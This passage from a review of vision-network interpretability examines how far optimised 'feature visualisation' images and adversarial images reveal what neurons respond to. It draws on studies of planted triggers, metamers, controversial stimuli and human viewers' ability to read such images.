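The training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. If it succeeds, each *v* is a direction the layer uses for one thing, and the optimisation loop can raise the matching *a* instead of a neuron's activation. The dictionary of features still depends on the autoencoder's training images, so an optimised image may contain patterns the dictionary can't represent.

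In an exploratory appendix, Stevinson and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders to examine attacks on a CLIP vision transformer. Each autoencoder turned 768 activations into 49,152 possible features. They collected 10,000 photographs that the network classified correctly, along with attacked versions that it got wrong. To check first whether the autoencoders preserved the attack, they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network.

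In layers 2, 5 and 8, the replacement hardly changed accuracy. The network still classified 99 per cent of the original photographs correctly and at most 2 per cent of the attacked ones. In layer 11, accuracy fell to 86 per cent on the originals and rose to 11 per cent on the attacked versions, which means the autoencoder there lost some of the information the network uses, along with some of the attack.

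The researchers then plotted how many features were active for original, attacked and randomly noisy images, how strongly they were active, and how much the sets of active features overlapped. They describe the results as preliminary and intended to test whether the approach is feasible. That caution is right, because the plots don't show whether the attack worked by using the overlap between feature directions, as the theory predicts.

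### How to read a neuron

In practice, someone studying a particular neuron can combine the optimised image with the other measurements. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Run a large set of natural images through the network. Record the neuron's standard deviation and highest activation, and save the images that activate it most, along with some from the middle of its range.
2. Run the unbounded loop from a grey image, from noise and from several photographs, including some that barely activate the neuron. Keep the final images, the raw perturbations, and the activation at each distance.
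3. Run bounded attacks at a series of sizes on a few dozen photographs and plot the sensitivity curve. Note the distance at which the neuron passes its natural maximum, and compare it with random noise of the same size and with other neurons in the layer.
4. Look for the pattern from the optimised images in the photographs saved in the first step.

Several starting images are necessary because the most effective change can depend on the image. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* found this even in cells of the eye, before the signal reaches the brain. The local change that most excited a cell varied systematically with the starting image, so no single most exciting image could describe the cell.

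If every starting point leads to stripes, and the top photographs contain stripes too, the neuron probably responds to stripes in ordinary use, and the curve shows how strong the stripes must be to activate it. If every starting point leads to static, and the neuron's activation passes its natural maximum at a distance of 0.5, the neuron really is sensitive to static. The top photographs are still a better guide to what it usually does, though faint traces of the static in ordinary photographs may affect it.

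Different patterns from different starts are harder to interpret, because the neuron may respond to several features or the optimiser may have found several versions of the same one. The photographs can help, especially those from the middle of the range, because the top ones may all show the same feature. If the photographs fall into clear groups, such as cats and cars, the next step is to look for a separate direction for each group and run the loop on those directions instead of the neuron.

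## Tests against answers known in advance

A neuron's optimised image can seem to match the photographs that activate it most only because the viewer expects a match. Several groups have therefore checked optimised images against a known fact or a prediction that could turn out false. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, started from the prediction that an optimised image that shows how a network processes photographs of cats should activate much the same neurons as those photographs do on the way to the "cat" score.

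### Following an image through the layers

They tested this on GoogLeNet's class scores, because the label says what each score should respond to. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten optimised images for each. For every layer, they then compared the activations of three kinds of pairs:

- two photographs of the same class, which gives the highest similarity one could hope for
- two photographs of different classes, which gives the similarity of unrelated images
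- a photograph and an optimised image of the same class.

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest and ignores their sizes. They rescaled the results so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. For example, if the raw correlation in a layer was 0.30 for photographs of the same class, 0.20 for photographs of different classes and 0.21 for the optimised images, the optimised images would score 0.1.

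The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a photograph of a cat had about as little in common with the optimised cat as with a pizza. The score rose only in the last third, where some rise is expected because the model gives both kinds of image a high score for the same class. Earlier work had described some of the low-scoring layers as responding to parts of objects, so the mismatch goes beyond edges and fine texture.

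A reviewer asked whether any unusual image would fail in the same way. The researchers recalculated the two reference levels with photographs from NINCO, a collection with no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same NINCO class still resembled each other more than the optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar subject matter therefore does not explain the result, although the optimised images may be much stranger than anything in NINCO.

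The researchers made these images with a prior, using the standard method from *Feature Visualization* with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Unconstrained static would probably score no better, since the constraints are meant to make images more like photographs, but this is a guess. The test also covers only one network, a design from 2014. Geirhos and colleagues found that photographs and optimised images produced more similar levels of activation in a robust ResNet50 than in a standard one, so robust networks might do better on this test.

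A low test score also doesn't always mean that an optimised image is inaccurate. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a neuron responds to the grass. The researchers point out that an optimised image of a cow on grass would pass their test, even though it hides the shortcut. An accurate image of grass alone would probably score lower. A low test score is therefore evidence against the claim that an optimised image shows how the network processes photographs, but not against the claim that the pattern in the image raises the score it was optimised for. The researchers recommend using such images to explore a network, not to confirm hypotheses about it. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images mislead while its ordinary behaviour hardly changes.

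### What a maximum reveals about other images

The same paper examines how much we could learn from a perfect optimised image. Suppose we know which images give a neuron its highest and lowest outputs, and what those outputs are, and we have to predict its output for another image. If we always guess the midpoint, we can never be wrong by more than half the range.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For any method and any network, there is another network with the same two extreme images for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some input. Very simple functions of a single input are enough for the proof. One function can stay at its minimum until halfway between the two extreme points and then climb to its maximum. Another can reach its maximum by the halfway point and stay there. Both have the same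 extremes, but at the halfway point the first is at its minimum and the second is at its maximum.

Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little:

| What we know about the function | Error that no method can rule out | Can we always tell whether an output is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | Half the range | No |
| It is linear in pieces, or always rises or always falls | Half the range | No |
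| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | A quarter of the range | No |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | Half the range, unless the limit is low | Only if the limit is low |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | Half the range | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | None | Yes |
| It is constant | None | Yes |

The row for linear functions with several inputs seems to contradict the earlier result that the loop recovers a linear unit's weights exactly. Pixel clipping explains the difference. Take two units with two pixels each:

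- *f*₁ = 0.99*x*₁ − 0.01*x*₂ + 0.01
- *f*₂ = 0.01*x*₁ − 0.99*x*₂ + 0.99

Both units reach their maximum of 1 at the image (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1). But for the all-white image (1, 1), the first unit gives 0.99 and the second gives 0.01. The fully clipped image shows only the signs of the weights, which are the same for both units.

Geirhos and colleagues note that if the inputs had no limits, the best image for such a function would be proportional to its weights, and one could predict its output much more reliably. Saving the frames of a run before the pixels saturate helps in a similar way. The theorems cover the end point of a perfect search, so they do not apply when one also has the path, the raw perturbation and the activation at each step. For a deep network, though, that extra information describes only the images along the path.

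The theorems also concern the worst case. They show that some network with the same extreme images would mislead us, but the researchers leave open whether ordinary training tends to produce one. Their argument extends to the photographs that activate a neuron most, so it gives no reason to prefer those to optimised images.

One testable prediction of the theory is that people should find simpler neurons easier to interpret. The researchers took 84 GoogLeNet neurons for which an earlier study had measured how well people could use the optimised images. Starting from photographs that strongly activated each neuron, they ran the optimiser and measured the angle between successive gradients. Neurons whose gradient turned less at the very start were easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The correlation weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a second measure, how far the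 path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with interpretability. They call this preliminary evidence, which seems right given that only one of the two measures showed a correlation.

### Pasting a real object into a photograph

An image that is good only for exploring can still suggest a hypothesis to test by other means. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, did this with an ImageNet ResNet50:

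1. Choose a source class, such as "bee", and a target class, such as "fly".
2. Optimise an image patch that makes the network classify photographs of the source class as the target class.
3. Look for anything in the patch that resembles a real object.
4. Paste a photograph of that object into photographs of the source class.
5. Check whether the network now gives the target class.

In step 2, the optimiser changed the internal activations of the image generator BigGAN instead of changing pixels directly, with a total variation penalty on the result. It also had to find a patch that worked across many photographs. The resulting patches, which the paper calls feature-level adversarial images, had shapes and colours that people could describe.

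The patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. In the example the paper highlights, the network classified a photograph as a bee with 55 per cent confidence. With a traffic light pasted in, it classified the photograph as a fly with 97 per cent confidence.

The patch might have worked through faint patterns that nobody noticed, while the visible circles did nothing. The same doubt applies to every readable optimised image. A photograph of a traffic light contains no optimised patterns, so something about the traffic light itself must have changed the answer. This test does not show whether that was the colours, the circles or the dark casing.

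The generator is a strong prior, but that matters less here than when someone accepts what a picture suggests without testing it, because the paste test can expose a false suggestion whether it came from the network or from the generator. The prior does affect which suggestions come up. When Casper and colleagues optimised the pixels of a bee-to-fly patch directly, without the generator, they got high-frequency patterns with no coherent object, so they had nothing to paste.

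They also made conventional class images for the same pairs of classes. The images for "fly" showed little sign of traffic lights. A blue object could make the network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one, but the images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". This is probably because a class image shows what is typical of a class, while the patch shows what changes the network's classification from bee to fly when the bee's features are already present. An unbounded run that starts from photographs of bees and raises the "fly" score relative to the "bee" score would be closer to the patch method than one that starts from a grey image and raises only the "fly" score.

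The published examples show that these mistakes exist, but not how common they are. The paper presents four paste attacks, and for three of them the researchers allowed themselves up to ten natural patches each. They tested 50 photographs per attack and displayed the six on which the pasted object raised the target class most. The average confidences they report are for those six only. An object that worked on just six of the 50 photographs, or 12 per cent, could therefore produce such a display. The researchers describe this part of the work as a proof of concept.

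### How often pasting works

Two years later, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, automated the search, which let them report success rates. Their program made generator-based patches as before, then searched 265,457 natural images for ones that produced similar activations in the network, a ResNet18. It excluded images if the target class was among the network's top ten answers for them. It then tested the 300 closest matches on 50 photographs and kept the ten that raised the target class's score most.

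They ran this for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, pairing it with the five classes the network most often confused with it. They also tried 100 pairs of unrelated classes, with clothing as the source and traffic objects as the target. A patch's success rate was the share of photographs the network assigned to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigned there without the patch.

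| Pasted images | Number | Share with a success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, all ten per pair | 50,000 | 6.9% |
| Similar classes, best one per pair | 5,000 | 19.3% |
| Clothing to traffic objects, all ten per pair | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A natural object that reliably changes the network's answer is uncommon even between similar classes, and the search found only one case between unrelated classes. The paper also reports that in all but one of the 5,000 similar pairs, some pasted image fooled the network on at least one photograph. This is easy to achieve with 500 attempts per pair.

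As a control, the researchers pasted in pieces cut from the centre of real photographs of the target class, with the same amount of screening. About one in ten (10.4 per cent) reached the 50 per cent mark, so pieces of real target objects did only somewhat better than the objects the program found. The comparison doesn't show how much the optimised patches contributed to the search, because picking the best ten of 300 natural images would turn up some effective ones even without them. Measuring that contribution would require a control using random natural images with the same screening.

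### Planted triggers

A paste test can confirm a weakness that someone has spotted, but it can't reveal the weaknesses that the pictures missed. For that, the researchers need to know the full answer, so Casper and colleagues planted weaknesses in a ResNet50 themselves. They mislabelled a small number of training images that contained a trigger, such as a fork, and trained the network on them until it connected the trigger with an unrelated class, such as "cicada". Security researchers call such a planted connection a trojan. There were 12 in all, four of each type:

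| Type | Triggers | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch added to the image | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82.0–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 30.8–42.8% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

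The team compared seven existing ways of synthesising images and two new ones. Four of the seven were conventional feature visualisations, which raised either the target class score or the activation of individual neurons in the layer before it, using either the Fourier representation or a coordinate network like the one Nguyen and colleagues used for their indirect images. The other three were TABOR, a method for recovering trojans; an adversarial patch made of pixels; and the generator-based patch from 2021. The new methods were a retrained generator that produces many patches and the automated search through natural images.

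For each method and trigger, the researchers made 100 images and kept the ten that scored best on the optimiser's objective. They showed these to 100 people, who had to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Each method had its own group of participants, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine methods.

The best single method led people to the right answer 49 per cent of the time. The two generator-based methods, the search through natural images, and the coordinate network when it raised the class score did best. TABOR and the Fourier images did worst and showed no convincing sign of success. Showing all the images together gave a higher rate than any single method, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the methods reliably revealed the style triggers.

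The Fourier images and those from the coordinate network raised the same class score in the same vision model, so the contrast between them shows that whether people could find the trigger depended heavily on how the optimiser represented the image. Images of individual neurons helped less than images of the class score. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together represent a trigger, and that many of the neurons' images showed features unrelated to it.

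Every method in this benchmark was constrained to some degree. TABOR and the adversarial patch were the least constrained because they optimise pixels, but both add penalties. TABOR's images looked essentially like random noise, which suggests that people would learn little about a trigger from such noise, even if it contains a trace of the trigger.

Some of the success rates may also be too high. A noisy image can by chance look more like the right option than the wrong ones, and the researchers suspect this happened with TABOR on some style triggers. Networks also tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so real flaws could be harder to find. Other tools had trouble even with easier versions of the task. Most of the 16 saliency methods in the paper struggled to outperform a simple edge detector at locating a patch trigger already in the image. When the team added the four patch triggers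 to the collection of natural images, the automated search ranked the true trigger in its top ten for only two of the four.

### Four secret triggers

The network also contained four triggers that the team kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find them by any means. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and each worked on between 18 and 40 per cent of images.

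| Entry | How it works | Triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Retrained image generator | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Measures sensitivity to written concepts | 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Direct pixel optimisation with weak priors | 3 |
| FEUD | Optimised patch, refined with a caption and a diffusion model | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Search through natural images | 1 |

RFLA-Gen2 also beat the earlier record of 49 per cent on the original 12 triggers. Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the altered network with an ordinary ImageNet network. Having a clean network for comparison is a big advantage when someone has planted the flaw, but there may not be one for a flaw that arises in normal training.

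Prototype Generation is the closest of these tests to an unbounded adversarial image. It changes the pixels directly, constrained only by random geometric transformations and a slight penalty on high frequencies. Its entrants identified the spoon, the carrot and the chair, but mistook the potted plant for a Christmas tree. Weakly constrained images can therefore contain enough recognisable detail for an expert to find a hidden feature. But the entrants knew the target classes and that a trigger existed, so this was much easier than looking at an image with no idea what might be wrong.

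They also had to change the objective, because maximising the class score tended to fill the image with the ordinary features of the class and hide subtler ones such as the trigger. They used a cosine similarity objective instead and added a term that pushed the images to differ from one another, but the ordinary features still tended to dominate. An unbounded image that raises a class score could therefore show an ordinary lawnmower but not the spoon that also makes the network output "lawn mower".

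### Repeating the search on random weights

Another known answer is that an untrained network has learned nothing about ostriches. If the loop produces the same picture on a network with random weights, the picture is not evidence of anything the trained network learned. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of control on saliency maps in 2018, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many saliency methods have failed such simple checks. For an optimised image, the control could run as follows.

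1. Keep the architecture, but replace the trained weights with random ones, or shuffle the trained weights within each layer.
2. Run the loop with the same starting image, step rule, clipping and priors.
3. Compare the images at equal distances from the start, and again at equal rises in activation relative to its usual spread. A random network may have very small gradients, so an equal number of steps could be an unfair comparison.
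4. Repeat with several sets of random weights, and have someone compare the pictures without knowing which network produced them.

A checkerboard that appears in both sets of pictures probably comes from strides or pooling. An outline of the starting photograph that appears in both probably comes from pixel clipping. Features that appear only with the trained weights depend on training.

The layer-by-layer randomisation in *Feature Accentuation* was a version of this control. It is good evidence that the bird features in those images came from the trained weights and not from the search method. The last stage, in which the photograph stopped changing, is harder to interpret. The random network may have contained no features that could change the image, or its gradients may have been too weak to overcome the penalty that kept the image close to the original.

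That experiment used image priors, so it does not show what unconstrained optimisation would produce on random weights. The result might well be static too, but static from a trained network could contain class information that static from a random network lacks, as the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues suggest. A person may not see the difference, so the control should also include a measurement, such as whether a second trained network assigns the images to the intended class more often than chance.

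## What human viewers can read from the images

A researcher who sees an ostrich in an image optimised for "ostrich" may see it only because she knows the label. Experiments with viewers who don't know the label avoid this problem, but between them they measure at least three things. Recognition means a viewer can name an object in the image unprompted. Agreement means a viewer who has to pick a label picks the same one as the network. Prediction means a viewer can use the image to work out how the network will respond to another image. Viewers can agree with the network by ruling out the wrong labels, without recognising anything. They can also recognise a fox in an image optimised for a neuron and still predict that neuron's responses badly.

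### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess the answers. Many of the pictures were fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved until a network labelled them confidently. In the first experiment, viewers saw 48 of the indirectly encoded images, which have bold, regular designs. For each image, they chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other 47 images. They picked AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance.

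Seven more experiments used other answer options and other kinds of adversarial image. In the first experiment, 98 per cent of viewers agreed with the network more often than chance, and in each of the others between 81 and 91 per cent did. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines classify images, including images that people had called unrecognisable.

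Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure shows whether people beat chance but not by how much. With 48 images and 48 possible labels, a person guessing would get one right on average. Anyone who got two or more right therefore counted as agreeing with the network, as did half of those who got one right. They calculated that 45 per cent of blindfolded viewers would have counted as agreeing by that rule. They then used the original data to calculate the average agreement for every experiment.

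The last column of the table corrects for guessing, using (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance). This gives the share of answers that viewers must have known if they guessed the rest.

| Images and task | Options | Viewers above chance | Average agreement | Chance | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirectly encoded, random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Indirectly encoded, network's second choice as alternative | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
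| Indirectly encoded, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Indirectly encoded, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Directly encoded (static), match an image to a label | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Handwritten digits with altered pixels | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| 3D objects with an altered texture | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

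(Each experiment had between 161 and 195 viewers after exclusions, except the one with 3D objects, which had 368.)

For the same 48 images, viewers' corrected agreement with AlexNet fell from 48 per cent with two label options to 8 per cent with 48. It should have stayed about the same if viewers had recognised the objects, so most of the agreement in the two-option test probably came from rejecting a label that obviously didn't fit. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched AlexNet on 24 or more images. A few images account for much of the remaining agreement, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like a chain-link fence.

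Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that people recognised most of these images. They compared the task to saying that a cloud looks like a dog, which a person can do without thinking it is one, whereas a classifier has to pick the best label from its list. This is a reasonable defence, and agreement between viewers and the classifier was above chance in all eight experiments. It hardly changed when viewers gave their own label instead of guessing the machine's. But they still chose from a list, so even the question "What is this?" did not test unprompted recognition.

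### Changing the options and the images

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, with about 200 people in each. In the first, participants saw ten of the 48 images, each with four labels. One group saw AlexNet's label and three picked at random from the set, while the other saw AlexNet's label and three that the researchers had chosen for sharing a visible feature with the image. For example, AlexNet labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the chosen alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

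Viewers agreed with AlexNet's label 49.8 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5 per cent when they were similar, where chance was 25 per cent. So viewers could use the visible features to narrow the answer down to a group of classes, but they could rarely tell which one AlexNet had chosen. AlexNet gave its label more than 99 per cent confidence with all the alternatives available. That figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast with people, because softmax turns a moderate lead in score into near certainty.

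How often viewers agree with the network depends on which wrong answers they are offered. Random alternatives make the network's label easy to pick, since it may be the only one that fits the colours, while lookalikes make it hard. Neither gives the "true" level of agreement, so an agreement figure means little without a description of how the wrong answers were chosen.

The choice of image matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images per class, and the network classified all five with similarly high confidence. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class, then tested new viewers on both kinds with random alternatives. The viewers agreed with the network well above chance on the images that looked most like the class, and below chance on those that looked least like it. A paper that prints only the best of several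 optimised images could therefore make them seem much more readable than they usually are.

Zhou and Firestone proposed that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class if the adversarial pattern is visible and also fools other systems, and if the attacked system recognises ordinary images about as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues tested something close to this with 20 evolved images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Viewers did better than chance when the alternative labels were random, but worse than chance when they were similar. With similar labels, two networks picked at random agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10 per cent of the time.

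Two design choices made low agreement more likely. One of the researchers had removed any images that did look like the class, and labels that other people had suggested for each image helped the team choose the alternatives. The experiment still shows that several networks can agree on a class that people don't see in an image, but it is weaker evidence about how often this happens.

### Static made by gradient ascent

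Only one of these experiments used images made by a procedure close to the unbounded loop. Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99 per cent confident of a chosen class. Viewers saw three such images next to five photographs of the class and had to say which of the three contained the object. They did no better than chance overall, and their accuracy was not significantly above chance for any single image.

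Zhou and Firestone found some agreement between viewers and a vision model's labels for static images, but their images were made by an evolutionary algorithm, and they noticed that many had a small shape near the centre. Viewers improved over the eight trials, which the researchers took as a sign that people can learn to read static. However, all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so viewers could also have improved by ruling out images they had already chosen.

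The gradient runs stopped as soon as the network was confident, possibly after changes too small to see, so the viewers may have been looking mostly at the random starting pixels. The experiment shows that a network can be certain about static in which people recognize nothing. It doesn't show what people would recognize in images from runs that continued for thousands of steps, where traces of real features sometimes appear.

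A perturbation may also shift a viewer's judgement without the viewer being able to say what it shows. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that even slight adversarial changes to photographs influence what people perceive. This effect is weaker than recognition or agreement in the sense used here.

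### Images on which two networks disagree

If an image is optimised to make a network classify it as an ostrich, and people see nothing in it, the result counts against that network as a model of human vision. It doesn't show whether another network would have done better, since the other network might agree with people or might make the same mistake. If people do see an ostrich, the image is a fair example of one, and most decent classifiers would label it correctly.

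Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore optimised images to make two networks disagree. To get an image that network A classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3, they maximised the smallest of these four numbers:

- A's probability that the image contains a 7
- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 3
- B's probability that it contains a 3
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 7

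If A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, while B gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 7, the four numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the score is the lowest of them, 0.7. The researchers kept only images that scored at least 0.75. They started from random noise and followed the gradient with no norm bound and no image prior. This is the unbounded loop with two networks in the objective.

When two networks give different answers for an image, a viewer can agree with at most one of them, so at least one network must be wrong about what the viewer will say. Ordinary test photographs rarely reveal such disagreements, because accurate networks mostly give the same answers to them.

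Golan and colleagues compared nine models on handwritten digits. They showed 30 people 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and asked how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits. People could give several digits a high rating or reject them all. A model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over the 30 people.

When both networks in a pair were ordinary classifiers, the images were meaningless to people, which counted against both networks. When one was adversarially trained with an L2 bound, the images showed traces of digits, and people's answers tended to match that network's. The best model overall instead had a separate generative model for each digit and chose the digit whose model best accounted for the image.

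A second experiment, with 60 people, compared seven models on small photographs from CIFAR-10. The model that best predicted people's ratings was a network trained both to classify images and to estimate how probable an image is. It did better than an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, so the architecture does not explain its lead. The two adversarially trained networks came next. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did.

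The ranking depended on the images, though. A conventional ImageNet network retrained for the task best predicted people's responses to ordinary photographs alone. On the controversial images alone, the top-ranked model's lead over the adversarially trained networks was not significant. Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may involve some generative inference, and their results are consistent with that idea but don't establish it.

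Each model was also a single trained network, so some of the disagreements could be due to chance in training. The method is hard to extend to more classes because the number of ordered class pairs for every two models would grow from 90 with ten classes to 999,000 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

### Metamers and what a network ignores

An unbounded adversarial image exaggerates something a network responds to. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested what networks ignore, using images they call model metamers. A metamer of a photograph is a different image that produces almost the same activations at a chosen stage of the network. If the network has no shortcuts around that stage, everything it computes later also matches, including the class label.

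For the linear unit from earlier, with weights (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, −0.05), a uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5 gives an output of 0.125. The image (0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5) gives the same output because the changes to the first two pixels cancel, so the two images are metamers for this unit. Gradient ascent instead moves the grey image in the direction of the weights, which raises the output.

Feather and colleagues started with random noise and, without using an image prior, changed it until the model's activations matched those for a photograph. Groups of about 20 people then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories, so random guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time.

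Metamers from the early stages of ten standard networks looked much like the original photographs. People recognized fewer of the metamers from later stages and were close to chance on those from the last stages, even though the networks still labeled these images correctly. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture.

Many late-stage metamers look like static, as unbounded images from standard networks do, but the static probably has a different origin. For a linear unit, the optimiser would change the starting noise only along the unit's weight vector and leave the rest. Much of the static in a late-stage metamer may likewise be starting noise that the optimiser did not have to remove. An unbounded run from a grey image has no starting noise, so its static comes from the gradient.

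If people cannot recognise the object in a metamer, the matched activations do not determine the features people need to identify it. The activations may still contain information about the object in another form. Ilyas and colleagues similarly altered noise to match the activations of photographs. The resulting images did not look like the photographs to people, but a new network trained on them could classify real photographs.

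Metamers from adversarially trained networks were much easier to recognise than those from standard networks, though still harder than photographs. Adding a smoothness penalty to the optimisation also helped for a standard AlexNet, but less than adversarial training did. Similarly, changing either the network or the search can make unbounded adversarial images more readable.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified AlexNets were about equally robust, but the one that filtered out fine detail before shrinking the image had much more recognisable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex.

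Other networks also mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of many networks, the metamers that were hard for people to recognise were largely the ones that were hard for other networks. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, and people's failure to recognise its metamers only partly reflects a difference between machines and people.

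Passing the test would prove little by itself, because a "model" that copied its input would produce perfectly recognisable metamers and explain nothing about vision. Feather and colleagues could not make metamers for the human visual system, since that would require access to a brain's activations. *MAME* instead uses viewers' feedback to guide the search for metamers.

### Predicting a neuron's response

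Prediction is the most useful of the three abilities for someone studying a network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether optimised images help with prediction. They used channels of GoogLeNet and measured each channel's average activation over the whole image.

In each trial, a viewer saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. The viewer then chose which of two new photographs also strongly activated the channel. Some trials used optimised images as references and others used photographs from the dataset. The ten people in the first experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised images, 92 per cent with photographs, and close to 50 per cent with no references. They were also more confident and several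 seconds faster with photographs.

A second experiment with 23 people found the same order. Experts did no better than beginners, and channels that people had picked as especially interpretable gave only slightly better results than random ones. With a single strongly activating reference image, accuracy was 73 per cent for photographs and about 65 per cent for optimised images.

One could call the comparison unfair because photographs resemble other photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. Photographs are therefore more useful references for this task, but they don't necessarily show more accurately what the channel responds to. For example, if a channel responds to dogs' eyes, a photograph of a whole dog will help a viewer pick another photograph of a dog, even if the viewer wrongly thinks the channel responds to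 fur.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test that should be harder for viewers who have only a general idea of what activates a channel. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch in a different place. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Viewers had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. Knowing that the channel responds to eyes should help, but knowing only that it responds to pictures of dogs should not.

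Each condition had 50 online participants. The margins below are two standard errors.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Optimised images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with optimised images | 66–67% |

Optimised images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. If they isolated what causes a channel to respond, as *Feature Visualization* argued, they should have had a clear advantage. Much of the accuracy didn't depend on the reference images, since a simple rule, choosing the copy whose patch hides less of the main object, was right about 63 per cent of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so a lack of effort or expertise can't explain the result.

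The test was coarse because the patch covered 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the picture, and could easily hide a dog's eye and much of its face at once. Accuracy also varied widely between channels and was higher when the two patches had very different effects. Optimised images might therefore still have an advantage with smaller patches or with channels that respond to something more specific.

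Both studies used the optimised images of *Feature Visualization*, which were made with strong image priors, so the figures of 82 and 67 per cent do not apply to raw unbounded images. Later studies with viewers, including those by Fel and colleagues in 2023 and Görgün and colleagues in 2025, also used constrained images. Raw images from a standard network would probably help viewers less, since in the planted-trigger benchmark the method whose images looked most like noise was among the least helpful. Raw images from a robust network might help more, because they often contain recognisable features even without a prior.

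The same task could settle this if the reference images were raw and were generated from plain grey, using both a standard network and a robust one. Half of the test images could be photographs and the other half new unbounded images, because viewers might learn to predict which piece of static a neuron prefers but not how it responds to a photograph of a dog.
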